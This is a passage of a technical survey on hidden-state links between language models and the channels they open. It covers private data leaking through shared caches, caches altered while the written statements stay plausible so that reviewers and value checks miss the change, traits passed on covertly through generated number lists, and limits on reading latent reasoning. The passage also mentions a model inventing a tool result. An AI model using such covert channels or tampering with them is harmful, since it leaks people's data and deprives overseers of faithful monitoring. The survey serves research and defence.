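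To find out what the sender uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's state at the line break:

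$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the corresponding difference to the hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect.

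Predicting what a model uses has proved harder than changing its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They removed the mark to determine whether it had caused a wrong answer, and tested whether their NLA revealed this. Its score stopped improving early in training, and none of their improvements to the NLA helped. They also cite a 2026 finding that several methods for reading hidden states, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

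Flamant and colleagues report no intervention on the sender's states for the Python pair. Researchers could find a direction that changes 139 to 149 in the receiver's program, then change the sender's state along it. They would close the return connection so that the program cannot influence the sender. If the sender's own answer changes from 7 to 6, the answer for 149 steps, the sender uses the number too. If only the program changes, the receiver is reading something the sender does not depend on at that point. The sender might still use another copy of the number at a different token, so researchers would have to change those states as well.

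The mismatched-message tests replace only the message and leave the sender's own computation unchanged. They show what the receiver uses, but they can't be used to answer this question.

### How the hidden states encode it

The factor problem from the Python experiment is to count the factors of $2^4 \cdot 3^5 \cdot 4^6 \cdot 6^7$. The receiver's program begins with the simplified exponents, 23 and 12.

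Flamant and colleagues describe this as an implicit simplification, but the output shows only that enough information arrived to determine the exponents, not what form that information took.

The same holds for any content that passes through a learned translation $f$. Suppose every hidden state $h$ of the sender became $Rh$, where $R$ is a reversible matrix that scrambles all its numbers. A different translation, $f'(x) = f(R^{-1}x)$, would undo the scrambling:

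$$f'(Rh) = f(R^{-1}Rh) = f(h)$$

The receiver would get the same message and write the same program, even though the sender encoded everything differently. The identity interface could not undo $R$, but it connects copies of the same model, which already use the same format.

Experiments can narrow down where the information is by restricting what the receiver gets. Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard NLA recovered some Taboo words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Averaging hidden states over neighbouring tokens made the secret word harder to recover, because the descriptions mentioned it mostly at the start of the reply. In another test, where Qwen3-8B invented a result after a tool failed, averaging over more tokens helped until the window became longer than the invented passage, so the relevant information seems to be spread over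 the whole passage. These comparisons locate the information, but they do not show how the states encode it.

### What the gate traces show

In Flamant and colleagues' trace of the word problem about prices, the signal to the receiver is strong when dollar amounts first appear, then later on words such as "total" instead. The return signal rises when the calculator returns a result such as 2300.87, and again when the sender uses an earlier result in its final answer. The researchers conclude that the gate has learned to select the relevant tokens without explicit supervision on which ones matter.

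Even if it has, the strength at a token shows only when a signal enters and how much of it. The Python pair and the pair in this trace each use one gate value $\sigma$ per token, which multiplies the whole vector. Suppose the translated state is (6, 3) for one number and (−2, 7) for another. If $\sigma = 0.25$ for both, the receiver gets (1.5, 0.75) or (−0.5, 1.75), so the gate value does not show which number was sent.

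It is also unclear whether the gate causes the pattern. The forward gate depends only on the receiver's own tokens, which are mostly filler while the sender reads the problem, so it cannot respond directly to a dollar amount. Its value could change if the receiver wrote a different kind of filler at those tokens. Otherwise, the differences must come from the sender's vectors.

That is possible if the traces show the size of the admitted signal, $\sigma \lVert f(h_p) \rVert$, rather than $\sigma$ alone. Flamant and colleagues plot this quantity in a trace of the prototype that pauses the sender during calculator calls, but they refer only to coupling strength for the coloured traces. With an identity interface, $f(h_p)$ is the sender's hidden state, so longer hidden-state vectors at the dollar amounts would look like a stronger signal even if the gate stayed constant.

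The return gate has a similar limit. It depends on the sender's own tokens, so it cannot directly detect that the calculator has just answered. It can, however, open when the sender's sentence reaches a point where a number belongs. This fits the prototype's trace, in which the return signal is largest while the sender writes the digits of the result.

The colours may make the pattern look sharper than it is. They run from transparent at the trace's median strength to full colour at the 90th percentile, so about half the tokens are blank and a tenth are fully coloured in every trace, whether the differences in strength are large or small. The traces also come from a few successful runs, not an average over many problems.

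Plotting $\sigma$ and the length of the sender's vector separately would show which one produces the peaks. Researchers could test what information a peak carries by closing the gate for a single token. If closing it at Tim's 139 removed that number from the program, that would mean the receiver normally gets the number there. If the program still contained 139, the receiver could also get it from the hidden states of later tokens.

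## Hidden-state links as unintended information channels

The interface in the Python experiment was meant to deliver a maths problem, but hidden states can contain anything in the sender's prompt, so such a link may carry other content too. Two other leaks are often discussed alongside this one. A service that reuses stored caches to save time may expose one customer's text to another, and a model can pick up a trait from text that another model wrote, with no live link between them. A defence against one of these leaks usually doesn't prevent the others.

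### Links that carry more than intended

Suppose the sender's prompt contains a customer's phone number followed by Tim's puzzle. Training rewards the interface for passing on what the receiver needs to write its program, but the loss doesn't penalise it for passing on the phone number too. The Python pair's gate scales the whole vector, so it can't pass the 139 and block other information in the same hidden state. Closing the gate at the phone number's tokens would not be enough either, because attention can copy the phone number into the hidden states of later tokens.

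*LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in systems whose agents deliberately share key-value caches. Each agent got a task and private input that the others were not supposed to learn. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the private input from the caches. With four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence, the attack succeeded in 87.1% of cases on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy violations by AI agents.

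They define leakage as the difference between two prediction errors:

$$\text{leakage} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ is the lowest possible error without the caches, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error with them. Comparing these errors gives a measure close to the usable information of Xu and colleagues. It depends on what this decoder can extract, so a failed attack does not show that the cache is free of private content.

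Asif and colleagues also tested PrivAct, which trains agents to protect privacy in their text. This training raised the privacy score from 0.42 to 0.82, but the attack on the caches still succeeded in 84.5% of cases. An agent can therefore learn to keep private information out of its text while still passing it on in its cache.

The LLaMA-8B results are less reliable. For all five methods tested, the published attack rates and helpfulness scores on one benchmark match those on another to three decimals. Separate measurements are very unlikely to match this closely, so this may be a copying error. The Qwen and Gemma results do not have this problem.

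Hidden-state links are easy to build between agents that share an architecture. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) explains that one agent's cache then fits directly into the other's attention layers. A link between different models needs a converter, which may lose private content along with other information.

### Caches shared for speed

Many requests to a language model service begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions. The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the service can compute them once, cache them, and reuse them for every request with the same beginning. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how the serving software vLLM divides this cache into blocks that later requests can reuse.

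Normally this reuse doesn't reveal another customer's words, because a request only matches blocks for text that it already contains. But it saves time, so an unusually fast response can suggest that someone else recently sent the same opening. A more serious leak is possible if faulty isolation, a log or a compromised machine gives someone a copy of the cache itself. Dong and colleagues recovered most of a long prompt from a single layer's hidden states, and a cache contains keys and values from every layer. The decoder that Asif and colleagues trained worked on caches directly, although agents had shared those caches on purpose. These experiments are good evidence that a stolen cache can expose a prompt, but they don't measure how often commercial services leak caches.

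Using the same model matters even more here than in links between agents, because a service can reuse a block only for the model that produced it. Different weights give different keys and values. But someone reading a stolen cache may not need that model, since Dong and colleagues' trained decoder worked without the sender's weights.

### Traits passed on through training data

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, one model (the student) picks up a trait from training data written by another (the teacher), without needing a hidden-state channel. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. A teacher instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571 and 298. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything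 but numbers. The student starts from the same base model and trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instructions. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 examples from a teacher that loved cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time. A student with a rank-1 adapter, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to one column multiplied by one row, named it 87% of the time. Penalties on large weight changes and more distinct examples also strengthened the effect. The researchers suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and a general liking for cats may be simpler than many small adjustments to number patterns. They report each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so the figures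 show how strong transfer can get, not how strong it is in an average training run.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed subliminal learning to low-rank adapters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it in a small model trained by plain gradient descent without adapters. Adapters can strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it.

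Cloud and colleagues explained it by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified version of the argument begins with shared weights $\theta_0$ and a teacher with weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ gives it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One gradient step on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

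$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the training inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ and the product is not guaranteed to be positive.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters. They counted a transfer as clear if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

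| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but some transfer occurs without one. Tests between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order produced 5,010 clear transfers, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training, which also made the students worse at ordinary language.

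Part of the signal comes from how often each number appears. The researchers took lists from an unbiased model and replaced the numbers with random ones, matching how often each number appeared in the biased teacher's answers. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, where the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's instructions act much like a fixed vector added to its hidden states, and that training on the teacher's answers builds a similar vector into the student. In its experiments, the vectors for some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, had little influence on the untrained model, and preferences for those animals did not transfer. Vectors also predicted a model's own answers better than another model's, which would help explain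 why transfer is strongest between copies of the same model.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on number lists to process an image generator's text prompts. The generator then drew the student's animal more often, but a colour or style did not carry over.

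Researchers can now put some of these hidden traits into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instructions that best explain a data set. If a teacher with instructions $s^*$ wrote the data, the average loss under other instructions $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

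The last term measures how much the answers under $s$ differ from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so the true instructions have the lowest possible loss.

SALVE first trains 128 vectors that take the place of the instructions while the model stays frozen. It then prompts the model to write out its instructions, generates several versions of each sentence and keeps those that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. In one, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that search for the text without prompting the model to describe the vectors never named the animal.

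SALVE also recovered traits from data that had not changed the student's behaviour, so training data may not be clean even if the student seems unaffected.

### What a text log of a coupled pair shows

A log of the Python pair would contain everything the sender read and wrote, the receiver's tool instructions and program, and the printed result. This makes the pair easier to check than two models that exchange only vectors. Flamant and colleagues chose tools partly for this reason, because researchers can use a calculator result that the sender cannot work out to tell what crossed the link and when.

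The log would not contain the hidden states that the models exchanged. For the cakewalk, it would show the puzzle in the sender's text, and spaces followed by a finished program in the receiver's text. It would not show whether the 139 came from the question, the sender's later reasoning or the receiver's memory. Anything else that crossed the link would appear in the text only if one of the models wrote it down.

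The sender's own account of the exchange is weak evidence of what passed over the link. In the logic-puzzle trace, the sender writes that it can "directly make use of my neural augmentation" and later that its interface has supplied the solution. Both statements are true, but the sender learned to write this way from the training texts and could write the same thing when no usable signal arrived.

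An operator could save the missing vectors, which would take only about 5 megabytes in each direction for a run of 1,000 tokens, but someone would still have to interpret them.

The gap is more dangerous if someone can change the vectors. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a system in which several agents each hold part of the evidence and send a coordinator a short written statement and their complete cache. The coordinator answered about 22 of 65 questions correctly, compared with 15 when the agents sent only text. Removing an essential agent changed 10 of 21 correct answers, so some answers depended on what a single agent had sent. Brito and Baquero then altered caches but left the written statements plausible, so a reviewer who read only the statements could not detect the change. In the strongest attack, correct answers fell from about 21 to 5, and a check for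 unusually large values missed every altered cache.

### How far present tools can read latent reasoning

Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words, which makes them a useful test for tools that might read the exchange between coupled models. One training method, CODI, teaches a model to replace its written reasoning steps with a short series of vectors, usually six.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small CODI model on calculations with known intermediate results. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. For example, starting from 6, the inputs 9 and 4 give 5 and then 21. They looked for these results using linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from hidden states to tokens at earlier points. On problems with two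 or three steps, they could read every intermediate result. With four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two results.

The model may never have computed the missing intermediate results as separate values. When a calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 50, for example, multiplying by 10 leaves just five possible results, so the model can often ignore much of the earlier calculation. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, such shortcuts mostly disappeared, but accuracy fell and the intermediate results were no longer readable.

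The model also may not use a value that is readable. In the two-step problems, the intermediate result was readable in all six vectors. The researchers then changed one input and restored the original hidden state at different points. Restoring it at the marker before the first vector could recover every correct answer, while restoring it at the later vectors recovered none.

A larger CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, gives similar results on three-step word problems. It stores the two intermediate results mainly in the third and fifth vectors. Replacing the fifth vector with one for a different value sometimes changes the answer to match, and this happens much more often than when the replacement is a random vector.

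In all these tests the experimenters knew which values to look for. Someone checking the Python pair could train a probe for the number 139, but would not know what unintended content to look for. Natural language autoencoders can describe a hidden state without being given a specific question, but their descriptions contain false details.

This is why some researchers want to keep reasoning in text. Liang and Pan point out that without written reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or using a shortcut. Researchers who decoded the larger CODI model argue for keeping written reasoning readable because it is one of the best current ways to monitor a model. They also argue for improving the tools in case developers abandon written reasoning. Asif and colleagues note that the contents of caches are also hard to inspect or restrict.

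### Defences

The LCGuard method of Asif and colleagues changes a cache before an agent sends it. Training alternates between a decoder that tries to recover private input and a transformation that tries to prevent this while keeping the cache useful:

$$\min_{\phi}\, \max_{\psi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}$$

Here $\phi$ are the weights of the transformation, $\psi$ are those of the decoder, and $\beta$ sets how much privacy counts. The published formula has a plus sign before $\beta$, but the training steps that the researchers describe require a minus. They compared LCGuard with PrivAct and with ADAPT, which adds random noise to the caches:

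| Protection, four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.780 |
| PrivAct | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.612 |
| ADAPT | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each agent separately | 25.9% | 67.1% | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all agents together | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.710 |

LCGuard removed most of the leak with a small loss of task accuracy, but the attack still succeeded about one time in five. A stronger decoder, or one trained for a different kind of secret, might recover more. The simplest protection is to keep private text out of the sender's prompt if the receiver must not have it.

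Other defences detect changes to a cache. Brito and Baquero attach a signed record that identifies the sender and the session and includes a fingerprint of the cache. Their check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The record protects a cache in transit, but a compromised sender can still sign a harmful cache.

Beheshti and Xu instead hide a faint pattern in the cache's numbers, which only someone with the secret key can check. The check succeeded on all 1,500 transfers with no false alarms, and the pattern did not significantly change the agents' accuracy. Because the key also depends on the input, the check rejected 99.8% of caches reused from another question. But each agent has its own key, so a compromised agent can still put a valid pattern in a corrupted cache. Later checks along the chain only partly address this.

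For caches shared for speed, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes computing a fingerprint of each block and checking it at every reuse. If the fingerprint does not match, the service discards the block and recomputes it. None of these integrity checks protects privacy, because an unaltered cache of private data passes all of them. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent customers from reusing one another's blocks, but the service would have to repeat more work.

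Guarding against subliminal learning requires checking the training data or the student. Removing every mention of the trait from the data is not enough, and restricting the student's weight changes can make the effect stronger. SALVE can search the data before training. Amjith and colleagues' weight lens checks the student after training, and it identified nearly every student's trait from the weights alone. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's usually weakens the effect but does not rule it out.

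### What it takes to open a link

The experiments with coupled pairs are no evidence that models open a hidden-state channel by themselves. A model that only produces tokens cannot write into another model's layers. Flamant and colleagues had to write software to join the two models, and the Python pair also needed training. Their runs for that experiment took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

LatentMAS transferred invented facts perfectly between copies of one model without any training, though programmers still had to insert one copy's cache into the other. Many links carry less information than their designers hoped. Cheng and colleagues detected no private facts passing through a C2C link between two different models. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate channel for each task and found no detectable benefit in their first attempt to reuse one on other tasks. They still warn that such a channel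 does not protect privacy, since vectors can contain sensitive information that people cannot read.

Subliminal learning can occur without a hidden-state link, through training on text that another model wrote, which developers do routinely. Flamant and colleagues also did this when they trained on word-problem solutions written by the same Qwen model, with errors corrected by Claude. Teacher and student therefore shared a base model, the situation in which traits transfer most strongly. But this teacher had no unusual trait to pass on, whereas the experimenters in the subliminal learning studies deliberately gave theirs one.
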